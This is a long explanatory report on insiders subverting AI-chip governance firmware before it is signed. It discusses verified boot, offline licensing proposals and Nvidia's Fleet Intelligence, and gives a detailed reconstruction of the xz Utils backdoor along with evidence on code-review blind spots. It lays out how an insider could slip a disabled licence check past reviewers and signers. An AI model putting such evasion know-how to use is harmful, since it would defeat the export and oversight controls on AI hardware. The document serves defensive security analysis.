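# Insider subversion of firmware code before it is signed

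## What a firmware signature certifies on an AI chip

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. On an AI chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU) in a data centre, it runs before any user's program and limits what those programs can do. Manufacturers publish firmware updates after the chip is sold. Because whoever controls the firmware controls the chip, chips commonly refuse any update that lacks their manufacturer's digital signature.

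The signature check works well against outsiders such as criminals or foreign agencies, because the chip will not load their malicious updates unless they have the manufacturer's signing key. It does not stop malicious code that is already in the file when the manufacturer signs it. In insider subversion, a person with legitimate access to the code, the build or the signing process (an insider) misuses that access, and the malicious code ships with a genuine signature.

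Insider subversion matters more when the target is governance firmware, which is low-level chip software that enforces or reports on a rule about the chip's use, such as a licence or location requirement. If a government relies on this firmware to keep AI chips from prohibited users, someone might pay a lot for one subverted version with a valid signature. A common safeguard is dual control at signing, which requires at least two authorised people to approve each signature. How much protection this gives depends on what the signature covers.

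### One update, from file to running chip

Suppose a chip maker has finished version 8 of the firmware for one of its GPUs. The release image, the exact file that the company will sign and customers will install, consists of machine code and a header that gives the version number.

The signing system starts by computing the image's hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a SHA-256 hash. The signing system can therefore use the hash in place of the whole image.

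Next comes the signature. The manufacturer holds two mathematically linked keys. It guards the private key, usually inside a tamper-resistant device that computes signatures and never releases the key itself. The public key it can hand to anyone. With H for the hash function:

- Signing: s = Sign(private key, H(image))
- Checking: Verify(public key, H(image), s) gives true or false

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature s that passes the check. The manufacturer publishes the image together with s, and a data-centre operator downloads both and writes them to the memory that the GPU loads its firmware from.

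When the GPU next restarts, a small piece of code that the factory fixed permanently in the hardware runs before the new image. It computes the hash of whatever is in the firmware memory, checks the signature with a public key that the factory also anchored in the hardware, and lets the firmware run only if the signature is valid. This is verified boot, which manufacturers often call secure boot. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's product brief for a version of its H100, a data-centre GPU. According to the brief, a device named the CEC checks the firmware before the GPU may start. The brief also lists rollback protection and key revocation, the ability to stop trusting a signing key.

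Rollback protection closes a gap that signatures leave. A signature of this kind does not expire, so version 5, with a security hole that everyone has known about for a year, still passes the check. The chip therefore keeps a hardware record of the lowest acceptable firmware version, in memory whose value can rise and never fall. One way to build such memory is with eFuses, microscopic links that the chip can burn through once and cannot restore. The loading rule is now:

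- Load the image only if Verify(public key, H(image), s) is true and the image's version is at least the recorded minimum.

If the minimum version is 7, the chip loads version 8 but not version 5. Installing version 8 does not necessarily raise the minimum, so someone has to raise it. Petrie proposes that owners do this when they first install new firmware, and that the factory do it before selling new chips. He would then want proof through device attestation, in which the chip signs a report about its own state with a private key unique to that device.

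Publishing a repaired version 9 does not fully fix a flawed version 8, because a chip whose minimum version is 7 or 8 will still load version 8. Petrie points out that a single flawed release can stay exploitable indefinitely on chips that last updated before it came out. Owners of ordinary firmware usually want the repair, but the owner of a chip with governance firmware may be the person the rule restrains, and so have a strong reason to stay on version 8.

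### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that a particular key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. The loading rule does not check what the code does. If the company guards its key well, we can also reasonably infer that the file passed the company's approval procedure, which is what people usually mean when they say the manufacturer "approved" an update.

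A valid signature does not show that anyone read the code, that the image was built from the source the reviewers read, or that the people who approved the image understood it. A signer's screen might show a product name, a version number and a hash. A subverted version 8 would have the same name and number as the legitimate one, its hash would look just as random, and the signature would be valid on either. Approving a signature without a trustworthy view of what the signed file will do is called blind signing. A second approver who looks at the same screen gets no more information than the first.

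So any assurance about honesty has to come from the work that precedes the signature.

### The release path and the people on it

That work runs through eight steps. Companies divide it differently, and in a small firm one person may do several of these jobs.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Write | A developer changes the source code, the human-readable form of the program | Developer |
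| Review | Someone other than the author examines the proposed change | Other developers |
| Merge | The project takes the change into its official source | Developers with merge rights |
| Build | Build machines turn the source into the release image | Build engineer |
| Examine | Testers or security analysts inspect the finished image | Test and security staff |
| Approve | Authorised people decide whether this image may go out | Signers |
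| Sign | The signing system applies the private key to the image's hash | Signers |
| Distribute | The company publishes the image and customers install it | Company and customers |

A developer acts at the start of the path and can do the least alone, because a reviewer checks her change before it enters the official source. To get a malicious change through, she has to make it look like ordinary work or an ordinary mistake. The build engineer maintains the machines that produce the firmware image, and he can alter the image without changing the source. Customers could then install firmware that doesn't match the reviewed source, even if the reviewers checked every change perfectly.

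A signer can do harm through haste, by approving an image without knowing what it contains, or deliberately, by submitting a file that skipped the earlier steps. Dual control is meant to prevent deliberate harm, because it forces a dishonest signer to deceive or recruit a colleague.

If the company's own management orders the subversion, the developer, the build engineer and the signers can all follow procedure and all internal records will agree, so no check the company runs on itself can establish whether the firmware is trustworthy. Signed firmware can also be inadequate without any malicious intent by management. A half-hearted implementation of a licensing mechanism that missed obvious evasions would carry a signature as valid as that of a careful one. Petrie expects chip makers to want any such mechanism to be cheap to develop and to disturb their customers as little as possible, so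 he proposes that auditors and researchers with no ties to the manufacturers review the design and try to break it.

Compromised accounts and insiders need separate treatment, even though they can leave identical traces. An account is compromised when an outsider steals a password or takes over a laptop and acts under an employee's name. Stronger logins help against this, and the employee may notice a change she never made. Neither helps against an insider, who logs in legitimately, knows which checks the team takes seriously, and can answer a reviewer's questions about the code plausibly. Someone who gains real access under false pretences also counts as an insider, like the maintainer who put a backdoor into the xz Utils compression library.

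Petrie makes a similar distinction for AI chips, between an attacker who steals the manufacturer's private key and one who gets an employee to introduce a backdoor or create a modified firmware version. An attacker with the stolen key can sign any firmware without going through the company, and the defence is to guard the key. If an employee tampers with the firmware instead, the company signs the file itself and the key never leaves its device, so guarding the key more tightly doesn't help.

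### Offline licensing, a worked example of governance firmware

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes several ways of building rules into AI hardware. Location verification lets a chip's owner show where the chip is. Offline licensing goes further by preventing the chip from computing without a licence. The paper identifies open research questions about both, and resistance to physical tampering is a major one.

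Petrie's proposal is the most useful for seeing what a signature has to certify, because he set out to design the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. He built on two reports from January 2024, one by Aarne and colleagues and one by Kulp and colleagues, that had outlined the idea. In his design, a regulator issues licences, each a small file containing the ID of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 cycles, which last a little under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

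The check begins after verified boot has finished. Say the chip's own ID is d, the highest licence number it has used so far is n, and its meter of remaining cycles stands at m. It finds a licence for device d′ with number n′ and allowance c. It accepts the licence only if all of the following hold:

- d′ = d, so that nobody can use one licence on a thousand chips
- n′ > n, so that nobody can use the same licence twice
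- c is a reasonable figure (a negative one, for instance, is not)
- the regulator's signature on the licence passes the check against the regulator's public key

The chip then records n′ as the new highest number, adds c to the meter, and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and checks for another licence. If there is none, it sends an error message and does not resume computing. None of this needs a network connection, so an owner whose chips have no outside connection can collect the chips' IDs and apply for licences by email.

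Petrie considers two hardware features essential to the scheme: firmware verification with rollback protection, and permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. Without the first, an owner could load modified firmware or go back to a version from before the restriction. If the chip kept n in ordinary flash memory, an owner could save the old contents, use the licence, and copy the old contents back. Storing n in eFuses would prevent this, but perhaps only tens or hundreds of bits are free, so a chip could use only a limited number of licences in its lifetime and each would have to cover a longer period. Alternatively, the chip could produce a new request containing random data at each start for the regulator to sign. Petrie rates attestation, duplicate meters and tamper evidence as helpful but of medium importance.

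He concluded from the H100's public documentation that the chip probably already has the essential features, though he could not tell how much secure memory was free. He guessed at three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, but called this a rough estimate because the details of the chips' architecture are not public.

The design uses two signatures of unequal strength. The regulator signs licences, and the manufacturer signs the firmware that checks them. That firmware contains the regulator's public key, so a chip owner cannot replace the key without invalidating the manufacturer's signature. This does not protect against an insider at the manufacturer who alters the firmware before it is signed. The altered firmware could contain a different public key, skip the licence check or stop the meter from counting, however securely the regulator stores its private key.

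Petrie suggests spreading trust among regulators by requiring several of them, or some fraction such as two thirds, to sign each licence, but about the manufacturer's key he writes only that it must stay secure. To deal with flawed firmware, he proposes thorough testing before release, outside review of the design and a bug-bounty programme. These measures are better suited to finding mistakes than to finding something a knowledgeable person has inserted on purpose.

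A signed licence names one chip and expires, whereas a release image in this scheme names no chip, never expires, and is the same file for every chip of a given model. One dishonest update could therefore void the rule on every chip that accepts it, with no more effort than an ordinary installation. Petrie prioritises attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, and he accepts some exposure to physical attacks because they may need expensive equipment and are hard to repeat reliably at that scale. By his standard, a dishonest signed release belongs near the top of the list. Theft of the regulator's key is comparable, since the thief could write licences for any chip. The repair for that theft is a firmware update containing a new public key, so it also depends on the manufacturer's release path.

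### What exists at the end of 2026

Licensing firmware of this kind is still a proposal. When Nvidia announced a new monitoring service in December 2025, it said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, has since become part of export enforcement and is easy to confuse with governance firmware.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional a year earlier. A neocloud is a company that mainly rents out computing power for AI. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, by Nvidia's count, and visits to customers' sites will continue.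 TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that there is no start date.

Fleet Intelligence runs on the server that houses the chips. According to Nvidia's technical post of May 2026, the customer uses standard Linux tools to install an open-source agent, a small background program, on each server. The agent reads data such as temperature, errors and utilisation and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It changes no settings on the server and cannot stop a chip. If an operator removed the agent, his servers would presumably disappear from Nvidia's dashboard, but his GPUs would keep computing, whereas under offline licensing they would halt. The post also describes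 no way to establish where a server is, only groups of machines that the customer has enrolled as sharing a physical or cloud location.

One part of the service does check the firmware. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the agent collects measurements of the GPU that the GPU itself signs. (The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, works with Fleet Intelligence but lacks this function.) A server at Nvidia compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says the reference values come from the same build process as the vBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The comparison should therefore expose a customer who has tampered with the firmware, but not an insider who altered the code before the build, because the reference values would then match the altered image and every chip running it would pass.

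The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows a mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one such as periodic on-site audits. It gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the demands new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could of course do it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not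 confirmed his account.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained it in November. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to its inclusion in the final package, and that he was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed. Congress still had to pass the package.

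The act would provide for locating chips but not for disabling them. If the Commerce Department required only audits, the firmware release path would hardly matter. But if it chose a signal sent by the chip's own firmware, that firmware would be governance firmware in the full sense, and a subverted version could report a false location under a valid signature.

Foster originally wanted to disable chips as well as track them. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from booting, but the act left out the second part. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that an early draft avoided mandatory kill switches and postponed more invasive enforcement until after a feasibility study. Infobae reports that Foster now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip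 to verify its licence before connecting, which is close to what Petrie designed.

Nvidia opposes such features. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, but part of its objection also applies to insiders. Firmware that can halt a chip without a valid licence can also halt a chip that has one, so an insider who subverts a release could halt either.

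## How a trusted maintainer backdoored xz Utils

xz Utils is a free package for compressing files. Its core is a library, liblzma, which other programs load when they need to compress or unpack data. Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble and publish complete Linux systems, rely on it heavily. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In February and March 2024 one of its two maintainers published two releases with a backdoor, concealed code that would have let him run commands on other people's servers without logging in. He had earned the right to publish releases by more than two years of useful work, and he signed both with his own key.

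xz is not firmware, but its release path had much the same steps as a chip maker's. Because the project worked in public, outsiders have been able to reconstruct what happened at nearly all of them.

### From first patch to co-maintainer

Lasse Collin had run xz largely alone and unpaid for over a decade when a contributor calling himself Jia Tan wrote to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. His first patch was harmless and added a settings file for text editors. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, used public emails and commits (recorded changes to the source code) to reconstruct what happened next. Collin merged the first commit from Jia Tan's address on 7 February 2022.

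That spring, strangers began to pressure Collin. On 22 April, someone named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had accepted four others. In May and June, Kumar and a second stranger, Dennis Ens, urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied on 8 June that long-term mental health problems had limited him and that xz was an unpaid hobby. On 29 June he wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. Many of the strangers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked data. Cox thinks someone probably created them to push Collin into sharing control.

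By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan was merging his own changes. He built his first release, 5.4.2, on 18 March 2023. Two days later he arranged to receive the bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tries to crash open-source programs by feeding them generated inputs. In June a newcomer called Hans Jansen contributed a small speed improvement that the backdoor later depended on. Nobody has established whether Jansen was an accomplice, though he reappeared in 2024 to promote the backdoored version.

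### The two bad releases

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the bulk of the backdoor to the public source, disguised as test data. The next day he released version 5.6.0. Debian added it to its unstable branch, where new software goes first, on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March. Jia Tan also emailed a Fedora developer to try to get it into the next Fedora release.

Jia Tan was soon short of time. On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, began reporting errors in liblzma on Red Hat's distributions. On 5 March the developers of systemd, the component through which liblzma reached the login server, merged a change that would have removed that connection. Jia Tan released 5.6.1 on 9 March, with altered backdoor files meant to stop the Valgrind errors. On 25 March Jansen asked Debian to adopt the new version, with support from another set of unknown names.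 Debian adopted it two days later.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor on 28 March. He had noticed Valgrind errors and remote logins using too much processor time on Debian unstable machines. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.3 seconds without the backdoored library and 0.8 seconds with it. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but he traced the code to xz itself. He warned the distributions privately and published his findings on 29 March.

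By then 5.6.0 had been out for nearly five weeks. Few distributions had adopted the backdoored versions, and most of those were still testing them. Debian went back to the older code and rebuilt its build machines. Collin took two months to check Jia Tan's past work and published clean releases on 29 May.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. They say the attack lasted 2.6 years, but the start and end dates they give, 29 October 2021 and 28 March 2024, are 2.4 years apart. Collin dates the first commit that prepared for the backdoor to January 2024, so the malicious part of the attack was much shorter.

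### What each check could have seen

Both bad releases had valid signatures. On the project's website, Tukaani (2024), Collin states that Jia Tan created and signed the archives for both. Anyone who checked a signature would have correctly confirmed that the file came from Jia Tan, the maintainer behind the attack.

Signatures did help afterwards, because the two maintainers had separate keys and users could tell their releases apart. A single project key would not have allowed this. Within forty minutes of Freund's message, Liguori (2024) replied on the same mailing list that he would trust nothing from the project's site, including older archives, because the attacker clearly had the signing key. However, Collin had made every archive that carried his own signature, and Jia Tan had never had access to the main website.

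The public repository held only part of the backdoor, in files that looked like the damaged samples compression projects commonly keep for testing. According to a note in the project written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of its test files had no readable source. The backdoor files did nothing without a script to activate them. Freund found that this script existed only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that maintainers upload for distributions to download. Such archives routinely contain generated build files that are missing from the repository, so an extra one was not suspicious in itself.

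Collin's commit-by-commit notes on Tukaani show that he regularly corrected Jia Tan's code. He fixed a memory leak, reverted a change he disliked and spotted a regression, but he missed the backdoor. He had once mentioned a technical setting to Jia Tan, and he later realised that this had given Jia Tan a good excuse to update the backdoor. In late February, a stray character in a build file disabled the detection of a security sandbox. The records list Collin as the committer of that change, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the flaw.

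Distribution packagers had a better chance, because they handled the archive and could have compared it with the repository, but few worked directly from repositories. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) examined about 61 Debian packages on which popular server software depends. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository. The researchers could not identify the source for 9, and the rest used separately prepared archives or other channels. The script acted only under conditions typical of the distributions' own package builds, and Freund thought the attacker did this to hinder investigators. An independent rebuild from the same archive, under the same conditions, would have contained the same backdoor. On 28 March, Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository.

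Testing with Valgrind revealed errors caused by the backdoor, but the attacker, Jia Tan, handled them himself. On 8 March he committed a fake fix as a diversion, and the next day he fixed the errors by replacing the backdoor files. An unrelated crash on Gentoo, a distribution that the backdoor did not affect, probably made his explanation more believable, because the crash came from an unintentional bug in the feature that Jansen had contributed.

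He had dealt with OSS-Fuzz months earlier, in July 2023, by asking Google to switch off Jansen's feature in the test builds, citing a technical conflict. Lins and colleagues report that an automated check labelled his request ready to merge because he was a listed contact with a history in the project. Google approved it quickly, and one of its engineers later explained that developers decide which parts of a project the service tests.

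Leaving the feature on might not have exposed the backdoor, because the malicious code became active only inside the login server. Newer tools may also miss a backdoor like this. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that runs a program on generated inputs for ten minutes and flags behaviour that is both new in this version and unusual for the program. The paper names three historical backdoors that Lily would probably have stopped, and xz is not among them.

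### Telling Jia Tan from an enthusiast

Przymus and Durieux asked whether Jia Tan's conduct should have given him away. They collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages, and classified his activity. Most of the lines he changed were documentation and translations, which build a reputation without attracting close scrutiny. He also reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions and announced releases. Only eight of the 1,020 commits were malicious.

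Przymus and Durieux concluded that Jia Tan's behaviour was hard to distinguish from that of a skilled and enthusiastic contributor. A maintainer who treats every such volunteer as a suspect will drive away good ones. Przymus and Durieux had no access to private conversations and acknowledge the risk of hindsight bias, but hindsight should have made the attacker easier to spot. GitHub evidently could not tell the two maintainers apart at first either, since it suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's. It restored Collin's account on 2 April.

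Single changes are also hard to judge. Participants at *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), an industry meeting on software supply chains, said that they could infer the intent behind a commit only from its outcome, and that bugs and malice can cause the same problems.

Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, they argue that a system combining several signs could have picked out Jia Tan for closer inspection, though no single sign was conclusive. They found that he changed an average of 132 lines each time he altered a file, compared with 47 for Collin. Some of his commits came at unusual hours, and his influence over the code peaked around the time of the malicious changes. His writing also fell into two clusters, which might mean that two people shared the account.

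They drew these patterns from a case whose culprit was already known, and compared him mainly with one honest maintainer. They did not measure how often the same signs would point to innocent people, and Collin's notes suggest that this could happen often. After the disclosure, people seized on a commit with an odd time zone, but Jia Tan had recorded it under Collin's name by agreement. People also speculated about a change that shortened the project's security policy. Collin had asked for similar simplifications and thought the change reasonable.

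### Would a second signature have stopped him?

In *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) designed a signature check for robot software and considered how it would have handled the xz attack. A rule requiring one signature would have failed, because the attacker's key was genuine. If the rule had required any two of three signatures, from an xz maintainer, a co-maintainer from a distribution and an outside auditor, they think the attacker would have had to compromise two keys or get the release past people who had really inspected it. They add that each signer must actually review the code, and they call their account an analysis on paper, not a reconstruction of the incident.

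They also give a formula for a dishonest signer's chance of success. If k signatures are required and the chance of forging one is A, which is close to zero, the signer's chance is 1 when k = 1 and A^(k−1) when k is larger. With two signatures the chance is A, which looks like near-perfect protection.

But the formula covers only forgery, and Jia Tan would have asked a colleague to sign instead. His chance of success would have been roughly q, the chance that the colleague approves the bad release, and better cryptography does not lower q. Qin and colleagues ran 15,000 simulated attacks and found that requiring two or three signatures stopped no more of them than requiring one. They expected this because none of the attacks came from a signer in good standing, which also means the simulations provide no evidence about insiders.

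A two-of-three rule also lets an attacker who holds one key choose which of the other two keyholders to ask for the second signature. Jia Tan would have held one key, and if Collin had held another, Collin would have been the obvious person to ask. On 20 March 2024, after both backdoored releases, Collin proposed Jia Tan as joint maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel. Collin would very probably have signed 5.6.0 if the request had included only a version number and a hash.

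To catch the backdoor, a signer would have had to list every file that was in the release archive but not in the repository, then compare each with its official original. This work is tedious but takes no special talent. Reading the repository alone would have missed the script. Freund found that the decisive line was absent from the official original of the file that contained it, so the comparison would have exposed the change.

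A signer could also compare the finished library with the previous one. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) had two AI models summarise the differences between the compiled libraries of versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0, then judge whether the update was malicious. GPT5 judged it malicious from either model's summaries. The smaller GPT5 mini judged it malicious from GPT5's summaries but harmless from its own. The result shows that the compiled file contained visible clues, but because this is one test on a backdoor that was already famous, it doesn't show how reliably a signer would find the next one.

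### The defences Lins and colleagues weighed

Lins and colleagues reviewed possible defences within weeks of the disclosure and called their analysis preliminary. One defence would require a second person to approve every change, which would have stopped Jia Tan from merging the disguised test files alone. However, the approver would probably have been Collin, and the script never went through the repository.

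Another defence is to verify a contributor's legal identity before making him a maintainer, which would have forced the attacker to reveal his own identity or to steal or borrow someone else's. Lins and colleagues point out that attackers can bribe or extort people into lending their identities, and that disclosing names would endanger some developers. They also favour paying maintainers, who would then have more time for review, less need to hand sensitive tasks to people they cannot fully trust, and less reason to accept a bribe. Pay might have protected xz better than identity checks, since the pressure campaign worked on an exhausted volunteer. Stronger login security would not have stopped the attack, because Jia Tan used his own account.

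A transparency log helps maintainers notice a release that someone else signed with their key, but Jia Tan was a maintainer who made the backdoored releases and would have logged them. Reproducible builds don't reveal a backdoor if everyone builds from the same bad archive, as Lins and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore recommend that distributions build directly from the repository, or that the hosting site generate the archives with an automated process that anyone can audit.

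Of all their proposals, this one would have disrupted the attack most. Jia Tan could have put the script in the repository instead, but Collin and everyone else who followed the project could then have read it. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes a complementary defence, a sandbox that isolates the phases of a build, and finds that it would have kept the backdoor out of the finished library.

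Lins and colleagues also suggest running libraries such as liblzma in a separate, restricted process, where malicious code could not have interfered with the login server. Phones and web browsers already do this for risky code. This isolation makes programs somewhat slower and, for now, requires a lot of custom engineering.

### A chip maker's advantages and disadvantages

A chip maker is harder to infiltrate than xz Utils was. It pays its developers, knows their legal names, and can assign several reviewers to one change. It doesn't depend on a lone volunteer whom strangers can wear down until he shares his access. It can also ensure that developers are never the only ones investigating complaints about their own code, which would have denied Jia Tan the chance to explain away the Valgrind errors.

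Employment is only a weak deterrent. Lins and colleagues reason that an attacker will always act in ways he can plausibly deny, and they report that many experts who analysed xz believe similar attacks are possible on closed source code. New employees also start with much of the standing that Jia Tan spent two years earning.

The company's larger disadvantage is that few outsiders can check its work. At *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a government meeting on supply-chain security, participants noted that users of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, whereas users of open source can trust the code and the process that delivered it. Freund had no role in xz, but he could install a new release, trace the slow logins to the library, compare the archive with the public source and publish what he found. A data-centre operator who noticed something odd in a GPU's firmware would usually have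 no source to compare it with and would have to report the problem to the manufacturer.

A chip maker could release new versions to a limited group first, as the distributions do. This practice kept most servers out of danger while the backdoor was undiscovered. But early users of governance firmware are less likely to report a problem. Freund investigated because the backdoor slowed his logins. A subverted licence check might just stop counting, and an operator who noticed would have less reason to report it because they would be getting computing time without a licence.

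## What source code review catches and misses

A developer who wants to put malicious logic into firmware must first get it past source review by deceiving or recruiting her reviewers. Studies suggest that human reviewers are good at spotting some kinds of flaw but poor at spotting missing or faulty checks, and governance firmware consists largely of checks. Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to miss the same flaws.

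### A review procedure for governance firmware

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard with graded requirements for source control and builds. The current version, 1.2 according to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, has four levels for source code. Level 1 requires a version control system, which stores each successive state of the code. Level 2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite and reliable evidence of who changed what. At Level 3 the system automatically enforces the company's own rules, and at Level 4 two trusted people must agree to every change.

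Level 4 is a reasonable minimum for governance firmware. The procedure below includes it and goes further in several places.

1. The company names owners for each part of the firmware, such as the licence check, the cycle meter and the build scripts. An owner other than the author must approve every change to that part.
2. The review system assigns one more reviewer from a pool of qualified developers. The author cannot choose this reviewer or exchange one for another.
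3. Reviewers read everything that can affect the release image, including build scripts, test data and generated files. No type of file is exempt.
4. An author who submits a file that people cannot read also submits its source and the tool that produced it. A reviewer regenerates the file and compares the two.
5. Approvals apply only to the final revision. Any later edit, however small, cancels all of them.
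6. No administrator can switch these rules off alone.
7. Only an owner can close a security objection. The author cannot.

SLSA lists named owners and the automatic cancelling of approvals as optional extras, the second for projects with the highest security needs. Two of its examples show why exemptions are dangerous. In one, a company requires no review for documentation, and an attacker submits a malicious program under the name of a documentation file. In the other, an administrator turns off the review requirement, adds his change and turns the requirement back on. The rule about unreadable files would have applied to xz, where the attacker disguised most of the backdoor as test data.

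Suppose a developer called Dana proposes a change to a licence check like Petrie's, which has to reject used licences both when the chip starts and when its meter runs out. Dana describes her change as a tidy-up. It moves the comparison of licence numbers into a new function, but only the start-up code calls that function, not the renewal code. A data centre could then renew its chips with the same licence for ever.

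Every line Dana changed may look correct. The fault is a missing call in the renewal code, and a reviewer who reads only the highlighted changes may never open that file. An owner of the licence check is most likely to notice, because she knows the comparison has to happen in two places. A reviewer who doesn't know this could still ask for a test that offers the chip a used licence at start-up and at renewal, and checks that the chip refuses it each time. If Dana submits a corrected version, both reviewers have to look again, since the correction might introduce another problem.

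They don't have to decide whether Dana made a mistake or did it on purpose. They can reject the change in either case.

### What SLSA's two-party rule covers

Two-party review often means that only one person besides the author reads the code. Level 4 in SLSA's *Source* requires approval from two trusted people, who can be the uploader and one reviewer, or two reviewers. Their approval applies only to the final revision and the place they approved it for, so it does not carry over to another repository. The review system must also show clearly what accepting the change would do. *Source* recommends, but does not require, that reviews cover security.

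Requiring a second person to approve code changes is valuable against an insider who acts alone and openly. SLSA gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, where a contractor with access to the code added a change that sent other people's money to himself. Nobody else had to approve the change, and a reviewer could have caught it.

An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from review, even permanently. The standard defines this as automation that the organisation has authorised for defined tasks and that no single person can influence. A typical example is a program that updates the outside libraries a project uses. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the standard's own list of threats, which includes an attacker taking over a robot account that has permission to skip review. The remedy listed for that threat is two-person review of all changes, including those a robot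 wrote. The stricter rule is the better choice for governance firmware, because a library update can alter the release image as easily as a developer can.

*Source integrity threats*, from an older version of SLSA, puts collusion between two trusted people to write and approve a bad change "outside the scope of SLSA". Version 1.2 describes this threat as "not currently addressed by SLSA", but adds that a company can require more reviewers or more senior ones, with diminishing returns. It also lists as not currently addressed a change that looks harmless but isn't, and a reviewer who approves without reading.

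An auditor should therefore take a Level 4 claim as evidence only that two authorised people approved the final revision, not that either of them understood it. SLSA also does not protect against a malicious maker of closed source software, so it does not cover the case where a chip maker's management orders the subversion.

### Which defects reviewers missed in Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on how often reviewers notice particular types of security flaw when they actually read the code. It examines Chromium OS, which requires review of every change and is the open-source project behind the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops.

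The study drew on 404,878 code reviews from March 2011 to March 2019. A search of reviewers' comments for 105 security-related words, with the results checked by hand, found 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect. To find the failures, researchers started from 239 security defects that the project later fixed and traced each to the changes that introduced it. They found 374 reviews in which reviewers had approved a defective change.

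The two groups differed sharply in the types of defect they contained.

| Type of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource after use | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Access outside the bounds of a memory buffer | 42 | 16 |
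| Missing or faulty check of input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |
| Insufficient check that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers are good at finding defects that a few lines reveal, but bad at finding those that require running the code or understanding a larger part of the program. Dana's missing comparison is the second kind.

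Typical failures of a licence check in governance firmware would fall under authenticity, input checks and access control. Reviewers caught the defect in 17 of the 160 reviews involving these three types.

The figures of 11% and 58% (516 out of 890) are not detection rates, because the researchers collected the caught and missed defects separately and by different methods, so the ratio between them depends on how they searched. Review may also look worse than it is at catching some types of defect, because automated testing is good at finding those types later. The contrast between types is still too large to dismiss. A more important limitation for studying insiders is that the missed group includes only defects that somebody eventually found.

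### Reviewing experience and the size of a change

Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model to see which features of a review were associated with catching the defect. The more reviews a person had done in the project, the less likely they were to catch it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This result may apply to senior developers generally, because reviewing experience and coding experience were so closely correlated that the model could include only one of them.

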